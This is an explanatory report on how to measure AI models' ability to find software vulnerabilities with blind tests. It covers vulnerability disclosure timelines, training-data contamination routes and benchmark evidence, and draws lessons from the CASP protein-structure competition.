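# Prospective blind tests of AI vulnerability discovery

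## Vulnerabilities, training cutoffs and the problem of a remembered answer

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private data or take control of a machine. AI systems now find such flaws in programs that millions of people use, and developers, governments and customers want to know how well a particular system finds them. A prospective blind test measures that ability by freezing the model first, then asking it to find vulnerabilities that nobody who trains models could yet have learned about.

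The order of events matters because models can repeat what was in their training text. Suppose that two models examine the same software library, and both correctly report that a particular function writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. One found the flaw by working through the code, while the other's training text included an advisory about it (the notice in which a project announces a security problem). A score that counts correct reports rates them equally. On a library whose flaws nobody has described, the first model may do as well as before while the second finds nothing. Asking for an explanation does not help much, because a model that already has the answer can usually produce a plausible explanation for it.

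*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that this difficulty is a large part of why Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, turned from replaying known flaws to looking for undiscovered ones. How serious the difficulty is for a given flaw depends on what people have written about that flaw and when.

### The life of a vulnerability

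Most vulnerabilities begin as an ordinary mistake in a commit (one recorded change to a program's source code) and can then go unnoticed for many years. Carlini and colleagues describe one in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, and Claude Mythos Preview found it in 2026. The faulty code was public throughout those years, so any model could have trained on it, but not on a statement that it was faulty.

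Eventually a person, an AI system or a fuzzer finds the flaw. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to other software and checks for crashes. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from the discoveries of Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, reports that the service has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects since 2016. A flaw is a zero-day until the software's maintainers learn of it.

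The finder then usually reports the flaw privately under an embargo, an agreed period in which both sides keep it from the public while the maintainers write a fix. Embargoes are customary, not mandatory. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists them among the common elements of a disclosure policy in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), but it doesn't require any particular policy. By this point much has been written about the flaw, including the report, the emails and often a working demonstration, but very little of it is public and some never will be. According to an older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, the kernel's security team treats reports and the discussion around them as confidential even after the embargo ends.

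In an open-source project, the fix for a vulnerability is a public commit, so publishing it starts to reveal the flaw. The same Linux kernel documentation rules out delaying a patch to wait for a catalogue number. The corrected lines may therefore be public before the flaw is announced, and they help show where it is. In CyberGym, the median fix changes seven lines in a single file. Wang and colleagues were able to write the benchmark's vulnerability descriptions from the messages that programmers attached to their fixes, which often give the location, type and root cause. They discarded cases where the message had too little detail. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working attacks, which makes embargoes less effective. This matters to testers because the official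 disclosure date can be later than the date on which the answer became available.

Public disclosure comes next, along with the CVE record, the numbered public entry for one vulnerability. A record can be reserved, published or rejected, according to the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*. Ideally, the organisation that assigns the number publishes the record as part of the first public disclosure. After that disclosure the flaw is an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known, whether or not users have installed the fix.

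After a vulnerability is disclosed, people publish analyses, news stories and demonstration code, and attackers read these too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Record, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI agent had discovered. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. The amount of this published material is growing fast. According to Greig, Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

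| Step | Text that it leaves | Can a training crawler reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The faulty code, with no remark on the fault | Yes, if the source is open |
| Discovery | The finder's notes and test inputs | Usually not |
| Report under embargo | The report and the correspondence about it | Not unless someone leaks it |
| Fix | The changed lines and the commit message | Yes, if the source is open, and sometimes before any announcement |
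| Disclosure | An advisory | Yes |
| CVE record | A catalogue entry | Yes, once the record is published |
| Discussion | Analyses, news, talks, demonstration code | Mostly, and more of it every year |

### Training and its cutoff

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The model does not keep a copy of the collection, but it retains a good deal and tends to retain best what the collection repeats. A famous vulnerability described on hundreds of web pages is therefore a worse test question than an obscure one described in a single terse commit message.

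A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, there is little or nothing in the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is dated 1 September 2026 and gives a cutoff of June 2026. According to the card, Anthropic trained the model on public web content, on datasets both public and private, and on synthetic text that other models had produced.

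If a flaw's fix became public in May 2026 and its CVE record followed in July, the record's date may put the flaw safely after a model's training cutoff when the commit's date does not, and the model might have learned the answer from the commit. Developers also state their own cutoffs, which outsiders can seldom check, and pretraining data is only one of five routes by which an answer can reach a model.

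### How an agent searches, and what confirms a finding

A language model by itself only produces text. To look for vulnerabilities, it needs a harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and limits within which it works. An agent is a model that acts through such tools, step after step.

Carlini and colleagues used a fairly simple harness. They put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection, and give the model a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, runs the program to check, adds debugging tools where they help, and repeats. It finishes by either reporting that it found nothing or submitting a bug report with a demonstration. To avoid getting the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers point each copy of the model at a different file,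 starting with the files the model ranked most likely to contain bugs. A final copy reviews each report and filters out the trivial ones. The container prevents the model from looking up an advisory during the search, but the model could still recall one that was in its training data.

A report comes with a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real by triggering it. Testers often judge it with a sanitizer, which adds checks around the program's memory operations when the program is compiled. If the input causes an invalid access, the sanitizer stops the program and prints an error report. This works very well for the errors it covers. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, and every one was genuine.

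A crash does not always mean a new vulnerability. Wang and colleagues ran agents on the current versions of 431 open-source projects. The agent triggered 16 crashes with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 56 with GPT-5, from which the researchers confirmed by hand 7 and 22 distinct zero-days, respectively. Sanitizers also miss some vulnerabilities. They suit memory errors, which occur mainly in C and C++ programs, but they don't detect a missing permission check because it doesn't cause a crash.

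Testers can check for some flaws by comparing two versions of the program. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, May 2025) assembled 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. One of them let a user of a web platform delete another user's project. The evaluator accepts a demonstration of this flaw if the deletion succeeds on the original code and fails after the missing check is added.

All these methods establish that a flaw exists, but not how the model identified it, because an input built from memory crashes a program just as reliably as one built from analysis.

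### Finding, reproducing, exploiting and patching

The term "cyber capability" tends to cover four abilities. A model may find a flaw that nobody has pointed out to it, or reproduce a flaw from a description by building an input that triggers it. It may also exploit a flaw by turning it into something an attacker can use, such as control over the machine, or it may patch the flaw. Prospective blind tests of vulnerability discovery measure the ability to find flaws.

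CyberGym shows how far apart finding and reproducing are. Its 1,507 vulnerabilities come from 188 projects and became public between January 2017 and April 2025. For each one the benchmark holds the code before and after the fix, and a proof of concept counts as a success if it crashes the old version and leaves the fixed one running. Wang and colleagues then vary how much the agent gets to know:

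- At level 0 it receives only the unfixed code.
- At level 1, the benchmark's main task, it also receives a short description of the flaw.
- At level 2 it gets, in addition, the trace of a crash, which lists the functions that the program was running when it failed.
- At level 3 it gets the fix as well, which is roughly the position of an attacker who studies a patch that users have not yet installed.

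Only level 0 tests discovery. An agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and about 9% at level 1, where it was also given a description of the flaw. Descriptions with a median length of 24 words therefore more than doubled the success rate.

A remembered advisory helps the model in the same way as the description provided at level 1, so a tester who thinks a model is working at level 0 may be watching it work at level 1. Wang and colleagues argue that memory can explain little of their results, because triggering a flaw takes a chain of reasoning that nobody has published. Their argument is fair for reproduction but weaker for discovery, because much of the difficulty there is knowing where to look, and an advisory provides that information.

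Level 0 is also an imperfect measure of discovery, because an agent that finds a different genuine flaw in the same code gets no credit if the official fix leaves that flaw in place. This happened in the CyberGym runs, where 759 of the agents' proofs of concept also crashed the fixed versions and led the researchers to nine zero-days.

Models that find flaws at nearly the same rate can differ widely in how well they exploit them. In an internal test at Anthropic, models look for flaws in fully patched open-source programs and then try to exploit them as far as they can. Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 all found something in about 79 to 80% of trials, but they reached the top grade, full control over what the program does next, 17, 13 and 4 times respectively.

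Patching scores seem to depend a good deal on how the patches are graded. OpenAI's Codex CLI agent scored 90% on BountyBench's patching tasks and only 32.5% on its exploitation tasks. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) tested two newer models on six serious flaws and found a low success rate. BountyBench passes a patch if it defeats the supplied exploit and the program's health checks still succeed. The 2026 paper was stricter, requiring a patch to close every known way of exploiting the flaw and make no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. The two studies also tested different flaws, so their results do not strictly conflict, but neither is a safe guide to how well a model finds vulnerabilities.

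### Ability in late 2026, and who needs a measure of it

The older benchmarks are close to useless for comparing the best models. In 2025 Wang and colleagues recorded a top score of 22.0% on CyberGym. A web summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *CyberGym*, gives 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for Claude Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026. By September Anthropic had dropped the benchmark from its system card as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. Epoch AI, a research group, observed in June 2026 that near-maximal scores had hidden a real gap between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in developing exploits.

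Automated vulnerability finders are now in ordinary use. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* dates the change to 2025, when systems such as Google's Big Sleep were finding real bugs that traditional methods had missed. Google now sells its CodeMender agent as a managed service (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*), and Anthropic offers a code scanner, Claude Security, to all its enterprise customers. The largest single result may be in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026. In one run, costing $1.2 million in model usage, an automated pipeline validated and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, each of which could give an ordinary user greater privileges on the machine.

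Developers need a trustworthy measure of a model's ability to find vulnerabilities because they use it to choose safeguards. Anthropic sorts its models into two tiers of cyber risk and restricts them accordingly. With Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, it began to allow searches for flaws in source code at every level of access, but it still blocked such searches in compiled programs, where attackers more often carry them out. If a model scores well because it remembers the answers, a developer could restrict it for an ability it lacks. Governments depend on the same measurements indirectly, because Anthropic also uses the framework behind the tiers to document its compliance with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

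The number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux kernel release has risen from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). Maintainers with that many to fix have to decide which tools' reports to look at first.

Finally, buyers have to choose between products whose results barely overlap. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a study in which the vendor Echo ran three leading models over the same three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false positives and the like. All three models reported only one of these issues, and only one model reported each of another 100. A customer who runs just one of these models would miss a good part of what the other two report, and couldn't tell how much from the length of its list.

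## How much known vulnerabilities inflate test scores

Researchers have not settled how much a model gains from having read about a flaw before the test. Their estimates range from no difference to a drop of about 20 percentage points on unfamiliar flaws. The effect is hard to measure partly because answers can reach models in several ways, and a precaution against one often does nothing about the others.

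### Five routes to the answer

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify leakage (any way for information about the answer to reach a model, other than through the ability under test) by the precautions that it gets past. Suppose that a tester wants to use a flaw in an image library, which reads a length from the image file and trusts it without a check. A model could get the answer by any of five routes:

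- Direct: the tester publishes the question with its answer key, and a developer's crawler collects both. Keeping the test private closes this route.
- Derivative: the tester keeps the question private but wrote it from a public advisory, and the model trained on the advisory. The remedy is to control where questions come from, so that no public document states the answer.
- Temporal: the tester learned of the flaw under embargo, when nothing about it was public. The maintainers announced it in March, and the tester now puts the question to a model with a training cutoff in June. To close this route, the tester has to use flaws that were still undisclosed at the cutoff.
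- Distributional: nobody has ever described this flaw, but the training data contains hundreds of similar ones, and the model reports a length error whenever it sees an image parser. Testers can detect this by altering the code in ways that should not matter and checking whether the score holds up.
- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test, for example in a version history that includes the fix. Testers need to clean and isolate the test environment and review what the model did there.

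The remedy for each route leaves the next one open. Keeping a test private is probably the most common precaution, but it closes only the direct route.

The distributional route is the hardest to judge in vulnerability discovery, because recognising familiar kinds of mistake is a large part of the skill. Carlini and colleagues point out that most people who find and exploit vulnerabilities also rely on known classes of flaw. Angulo and colleagues allow for this by counting prior exposure as leakage only when it lets a model score without the ability the score is meant to measure. A model that has learned that length errors are common has found a flaw if it confirms that a particular length goes unchecked, but not if it reports a length error in every parser.

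One way to tell them apart is to show the model the corrected code as well. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) gave models the relevant code from before and after the fixes for 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Some models called nearly everything vulnerable, and others called nearly everything safe. The best score was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why a private test can leak from the first day

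Testers need a correct answer key, and the most trustworthy source is usually the public record, where maintainers have confirmed the flaw, fixed it and published an advisory. But AI models can be trained on that same record. Angulo and colleagues therefore describe a private test built on public evidence as contaminated from its creation, and name cybersecurity among the fields where this is endemic.

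If a company writes 200 questions from last year's advisories and keeps them private, a model with a training cutoff this year may still have trained on all 200 answers before the first test. Keeping the questions private hides only their wording, and the model can learn the answers from the advisories without it.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how tests with restricted access can still enter training data indirectly, for instance when someone merges them into a larger dataset or trains a new model on an older model's output.

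EVMbench blocked some of the ways AI models can learn about known vulnerabilities, but not others. OpenAI released the benchmark with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026 to test how well AI agents find, patch and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such contracts, reviewed the dataset. The 120 vulnerabilities in it come from 40 audits, mainly public audit contests held in 2024 and 2025. The training cutoff was May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so both models had probably trained on some of the audit reports.

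The benchmark's creators turned off web access during the test and added a canary string, a distinctive marker that helps developers recognise the benchmark's files and exclude them from future training data. Neither measure helps if a model has already been trained on the audit reports. OpenZeppelin's review shows that such exposure is likely, but not how much it raised the scores, because OpenZeppelin did not compare scores on older and newer vulnerabilities.

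In their review, OpenZeppelin's researchers also concluded that four vulnerabilities listed as high-severity were not real, a problem that newer questions would not solve. They concentrated on audits from after August 2025, where memory was least likely to help. One of the four vulnerabilities depended on a number wrapping around when it fell below zero, but the contract's compiler version stops the transaction when that happens. Such errors in the answer key penalise a model for reading the code correctly. They also reward a model for repeating a mistaken report that is old enough to be in its training data. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check its objections against the code.

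### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar flaws

The clearest evidence that leaked answers raise scores comes from *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which deliberately put 20% of a test set into the data used for fine-tuning, a round of additional training on a narrower task. The leak raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, and larger leaks raised it almost in proportion. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of a model's reports that are correct, with recall, the share of the real flaws that it finds. The size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial model, because fine-tuning on test questions is a much more concentrated exposure than including one advisory in an enormous general collection of training data.

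The largest reported gap for commercial models comes from the 2025 paper *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* Dozono, Engesser and colleagues tested five models on 100 published vulnerabilities, each from a different open-source Java project, and on 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program whose source code and security reports have never been public. Each model received the complete files that programmers later changed to fix the flaw, and had to name the methods (individual routines) at fault. It scored a hit if one of its reports included at least one method that the fix had changed.

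| Model | Precision, open-source | Precision, Teamscale | Recall, open-source | Recall, Teamscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 22% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 26% | 74% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 76% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | 43% | 42% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 46% |

Every model did worse on Teamscale. Average precision fell from 56% to 34%, and F1 fell by about 20 points. The fall in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

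Remembered answers may not explain the whole gap. Models are also generally familiar with popular open-source projects, which could raise their scores there even if they had never read an advisory about them. The two sets of flaws may also differ in difficulty. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that Teamscale is a single system and could be an outlier. They sorted the flaws into two broad classes, access control and injection (tricking a program into treating data as commands). The average drop was larger for access control, where all the open-source flaws were of one type, in which an attacker reaches files outside a permitted folder. Teamscale's developers don't label their flaws so finely, so its access-control class may contain quite different mistakes. On injection flaws, GPT-4o did slightly better on Teamscale, though there were only ten of them.

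The same researchers tried to separate the effect of memory on scores from that of difficulty by dividing the open-source flaws by date. F1 was lower for all five models on the 19 flaws with CVE records from 2023 onwards than on the 81 older ones, but most of the differences were not significant. Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The choice of dates weakens it further, because 18 of the 19 newer records date from 2023 and the two Claude models have cutoffs in April and October 2024, so nearly all the supposedly unseen flaws were public before those cutoffs. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which have the earliest cutoffs, were the only models to show a significant drop on any measure. Memory would produce that pattern, but chance could also produce it with only 19 newer flaws.

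*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in performance between 15 vulnerabilities whose CVE numbers were reserved before the models' cutoffs and 15 whose numbers were reserved afterwards. GPT-4o patched five of the older vulnerabilities and six of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku patched three older and two newer. GPT-4o built a working proof of concept for one older vulnerability and no newer ones, and Claude 3 Haiku built none.

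Each reported gap of 6.7 percentage points is therefore a difference of one vulnerability. A sample this small was unlikely to reveal an effect unless it was very large. For GPT-4o's patches, the drop would have been significant on a standard exact test only if the model had failed on every newer vulnerability. Scores also vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues ran one combination of agent and model five times, the success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, which is larger than the 6.7-point gaps.

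For *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built 12 vulnerable web systems containing 291 known weaknesses and tested nine models on separate stages of an attack. For each model, they compared the vulnerabilities disclosed before its cutoff with all the others, and concluded that the models had no consistent advantage on the older ones.

The results for each stage, however, are very consistent across models. All nine models did better on the older group at listing possible weaknesses, with overlap with the experts' list 0.10 to 0.30 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. All nine did worse on the older group at writing working exploits, by 0.29 to 0.75. Memory might explain the higher overlap, but it certainly doesn't explain the lower exploit scores.

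The way Yang and colleagues formed the groups probably explains more. They put 83 undisclosed or uncatalogued weaknesses, including weak passwords and faulty settings, in the newer group for every model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that group has 96 weaknesses, so only 13 are vulnerabilities that became public after the model's cutoff. The comparison is therefore mostly between catalogued vulnerabilities and other kinds of weakness. Yang and colleagues note that uncatalogued weaknesses are harder to look up because their descriptions are scattered across blogs and forums. These weaknesses may also be easier to exploit, since logging in with a weak password takes little code.

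Zibaeirad and Vieira likewise report no measurable advantage from contamination when they compare kernel vulnerabilities from before and after the start of 2025. But their models barely beat guessing, so scores had little room to fall on newer flaws, and the result is weak evidence about more capable models. Their inspection of three public training datasets is more informative. They found that 84% of the samples that nominally overlapped with their test gave a model nothing useful to remember, for instance because the vulnerable function was missing from the dataset. Counting shared CVE numbers can therefore exaggerate contamination, since a shared number is weak evidence that a model has seen the answer.

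Models sometimes use published answers. When Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux kernel vulnerabilities, in a few cases, including CVE-2024-1086, it referred to walkthroughs that other people had published. This was a test of exploitation, not discovery, and Carlini and colleagues don't estimate how the model would have done without the walkthroughs.

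Differences in the tasks also help explain why the studies disagree. Remembering a vulnerability helps a model only when the test withholds the information it remembers. For the proof-of-concept task, Lee and colleagues gave the model a description of the flaw and a sanitizer's crash report, which is much of what an advisory would have supplied. Dozono and colleagues gave no description, so a model that remembered which method the programmers had fixed already had the complete answer. Their study would probably show a larger gap even if both groups had used the same models and vulnerabilities.

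The models in these three comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and it is hard to guess how the effect has changed since. Angulo and colleagues cite a machine translation experiment in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much for an eight-billion-parameter model as for a one-billion-parameter model. If the same holds for vulnerabilities, contamination can change the ranking of models as well as raise their scores. But a model that can find most flaws without remembering them has less to gain from contamination.

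### Looking for memory when the training data is secret

People outside a company can't search its training data, so they have to infer from a model's behaviour what the data contains. One simple test is to withhold information that a model would need to solve a problem it hadn't been trained on. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes such a test on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software bugs. Given the text of a bug report but none of the code, models named the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy, compared with up to 53% on other projects. The difference suggests that the models' training data included the benchmark's projects, though the 53% shows that the text of a bug report is often enough to identify the file.

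A vulnerability tester could do something similar by giving a model the name and version of a program, withholding the code, and asking where the flaw is. A specific and correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had memorized the flaw, especially if it could not do the same for flaws disclosed after its training cutoff.

Other methods look for statistical traces. *BenchChecker* (2026) measures how a model responds to projects that appeared after its cutoff, which it can't have seen, and uses this as the baseline for judging older ones. The method detected the projects behind two bug-fixing benchmarks in the training data of every closed model in the study. These models also scored significantly lower on the samples that remained after decontamination. But a project's code may be in the training data without any description of its flaws, so detecting the project doesn't show that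 the model saw the answers.

A negative result is even harder to interpret. A model may fail to recite an advisory when given its number, yet recognise the function when shown the code. It may also use what it remembers without mentioning the source, so a transcript with no citations is weak evidence that it remembered nothing. Angulo and colleagues conclude that detection can reveal a problem but can never rule one out. They add that, for every route through training, detection requires either the training data or an assumption about how memorisation affects a model's output, and that recent research has found such assumptions fragile. If a model reproduces a benchmark's canary string, the benchmark's own files were probably in its training data, but this test cannot detect training on an advisory from a project's website, which carries no canary.

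With open training data, researchers could replace much of this inference with a direct search. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives Olmo 3 as an example of a model whose published data permits such an audit. For every vulnerability in a test, a researcher could count how often the advisory, the fix and any published analysis each appear in the data. The researcher could then compare scores on flaws that appear there with scores on flaws that don't, whatever their official dates. If success rose with the number of copies among flaws of similar difficulty, that would be good evidence of memorization. Researchers with enough computing power could also train two copies of a model, one with the advisories and one without.

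A search for exact phrases would miss paraphrases, which are common when developers train on text generated by other models. The result would also apply only to the open model, because companies' strongest models have different training data. But those companies could run the same search privately and publish the number of matches for a particular test.

### What evaluators disclose

Readers of a published score can seldom tell which routes the testers closed. Angulo and colleagues examined 41 documents on AI evaluations, not only security evaluations, and kept 38: 12 developer system cards, 19 benchmark papers and seven third-party reports. Two outside coders read each document and recorded what it disclosed about the first capability score in its text. A member of the team settled their disagreements.

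| Route | Documents that state a control in full | Documents that at least mention one |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 of 38 | 8 of 38 |
| Derivative | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 |
| Temporal | 3 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Distributional | 3 of 38 | 4 of 38 |
| Acquired | 1 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The last row covers only evaluations in which the model had some access to outside information. No document addressed all five routes, and no system card fully stated a control for any of them. The documents were weakest on the derivative route, which matters most for tests built from advisories.

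These figures are rough. The coders agreed only modestly after correcting for chance, and looking only at the first score misses any better-documented evaluation later in the document. A system card may also cover dozens of evaluations with little room for each, so some testers will have taken precautions that they didn't report. But security research has a similar record. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences and found demonstrated or likely data leakage in more than a fifth of them. They looked for nine kinds of methodological problem in all, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases they found.

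Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short form to each score, with an entry for every route and "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Evaluators can usually fill in the distributional and acquired entries themselves, by altering the test cases and reading the transcripts. They often need the developer's help with the other three, since only the developer can search the training data or vouch for the cutoff. When a cutoff is available, separating the scores by date takes almost no effort. *JavaVulBench* (2026) includes a tool that splits the test set for each model into flaws published before and after the model's cutoff in 30 to 90 seconds.

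## How CASP tests protein structure prediction blind, and what carries over

Biologists who compute the shapes of proteins have had a blind test since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is fairly easy to obtain. Determining a single structure is much harder and can take crystallographers years, according to Chen in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*.

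A program that computes the structure from the sequence could save most of that time, but only if biologists can trust it. The blind test, called Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), began because such programs were too often untrustworthy. Its organisers recall in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, a report on the seventh round, that peer review was not working as it should and objective testing was lacking. As a result, misleading claims were published far more often than in most other disciplines. Researchers can adjust a method until it reproduces the structures they already know, which is poor evidence that it will work on a new protein.

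CASP's best-known result would have been much less convincing without the blinding. Entries are commonly scored from 0 to 100 by their physical similarity to the real structure, and Chen reports that scores generally lay between the 30s and the 50s until 2020. That year, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 scored in the 90s, even on the hardest class of proteins. DeepMind had trained it on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures. A high score on archived proteins might therefore have come from memorization, but the CASP structures were not yet public. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to assess the entries, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that the computed structures were often essentially indistinguishable from the experimental ones.

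### One round, step by step

A round depends on laboratories that have solved a structure, or expect to solve one soon, and have not published it. For the 2026 round, the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets* asked them to keep the data out of papers, preprints, conference materials and the public archive until the modelling phase was over. A laboratory can still deposit its structure in the archive immediately, because the archive will hold it back, currently for eight weeks. In return, CASP invites the laboratories to co-author papers in a special journal issue, and they may keep their data confidential after the assessment.

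The organisers decide within three days whether to use a structure. They now look for structures that are hard to predict, and as a rule of thumb they consider a protein probably too easy if AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, models it well.

They then release the sequences, at most three a day, over about 13 weeks. Many targets are complexes of several chains. In 2026 the organisers first released these targets without the number of copies of each chain, then again with it. When CASP tried this in 2024, many groups worked out the right numbers for about 70% of the targets, usually from known related complexes. CyberGym similarly varies the hints it gives.

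For each target, automated servers have 72 hours to submit and groups with human experts usually have two weeks, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Questions and Answers* page. The expert groups had three weeks in 2022 (Kryshtafovych, Antczak and colleagues, 2023, *New prediction categories in CASP15*). The submission system checks each entry's format and arrival time, then stores it until the target's structure is available. A group may normally submit up to five models (computed structures), but the assessors concentrate on the one it ranks first, according to the Center's *Message Board* (2024).

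CASP sets separate deadlines for servers, which are programs working alone, and for experts working with programs, so it can distinguish what each achieves. The experts did better for much of CASP's history, but in 2024 the best individual entrant on single proteins was a server.

After the deadline, the laboratories' data go to independent assessors. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* describes CASP as double blind, because the predictors do not know the structures and the assessors do not know whose predictions they are judging. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) page, assessors may not compete in the parts they assess, and entrants may not send them queries directly. Assessors can introduce new measures, but where possible they also apply the previous round's criteria so readers can see the effect of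 the change.

CASP publishes all predictions and numerical results shortly before a conference. Groups that don't describe their methods in an abstract cannot give a talk or be recognised by the assessors. The organisers had found that CASP drew attention to results at the expense of methods. They have allowed some exceptions to encourage newcomers. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP anonymous participation policy*, from the 2018 round, let a group apply to compete anonymously, and CASP would not normally release that group's abstract.

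### Size, leaks and money

CASP is large for an academic test. The figures below come from two Protein Structure Prediction Center pages, *CASP14* (2020) and the mid-season count *CASP17 in numbers* (2026), and from the organisers' overview of the 2024 round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026).

| Round | Entrants | Models submitted | Targets |
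|---|---|---|---|
| CASP14 (2020) | Nearly 100 groups | More than 67,000 | 90 |
| CASP16 (2024) | 110 groups with 200 methods | More than 128,000 | 101 |
| CASP17 (2026), partway through | 269 registrations, 74 of them servers | 25,945 | 31 protein, 35 RNA and 5 mixed |

A laboratory may register more than once, so the 269 registrations are more comparable to the 200 methods of 2024 than to the 110 groups.

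CASP holds a season of about three months every two years. It explained in a call to laboratories that a season could bring in over 100 structures but too few membrane proteins and proteins with new kinds of fold, so it started CASP ROLL, which accepted those targets at any time. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP ROLL* page, the organisers posted targets all year as they arrived, and during the regular 2012 season they posted suitable ones to both experiments. beta_helix, a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, told its players that servers had three days to respond and other groups had at least three weeks.

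In CASP ROLL, the Protein Data Bank released the structure of the fourth target a week early, while groups were still working on it. The organisers cancelled the target and promised a new one the next day, according to their email, which beta_helix quotes in *Fourth CASP ROLL target R0004 has been cancelled*. Cancellations are normal when a test relies on answers that are not yet public, since a laboratory may also fail to solve its structure in time. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP1* to CASP9 archive shows nine cancellations among the 104 targets of the seventh round. A vulnerability test should therefore start with more targets than it needs.

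The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has been CASP's main funder. Its grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024), shows an award of $638,990 to the University of California, Davis, for fiscal year 2024. At that rate, a two-year round receives about $1.3 million, or roughly $12,700 for each of the 101 targets in 2024. The true cost is much higher, because the laboratories contribute structures they have already paid to determine, and outside teams do the assessment.

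The grant's project period ended on 31 May 2025. *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* describes sustained NIH support from 1994 to 2025 and cites CASP's recent funding difficulties as a sign that such institutions are fragile. The 2026 round went ahead anyway, and its website still lists an NIH institute as sponsor.

Predictions for that round closed on 11 September 2026, and the conference took place in Rome. A 30 November report for China's Xinhua news agency, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), announced that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several first places. These included the overall score for single proteins and the ranking for immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target. The information came from the supercomputing centre, which was part of the team.

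### The rules side by side

Most of CASP's rules have a direct counterpart in a test of vulnerability discovery. The main difficulties are deciding what counts as a correct answer and handling dangerous answers.

| CASP's rule | Counterpart in a vulnerability test | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside laboratories supply the targets | Maintainers and independent finders supply them | Yes |
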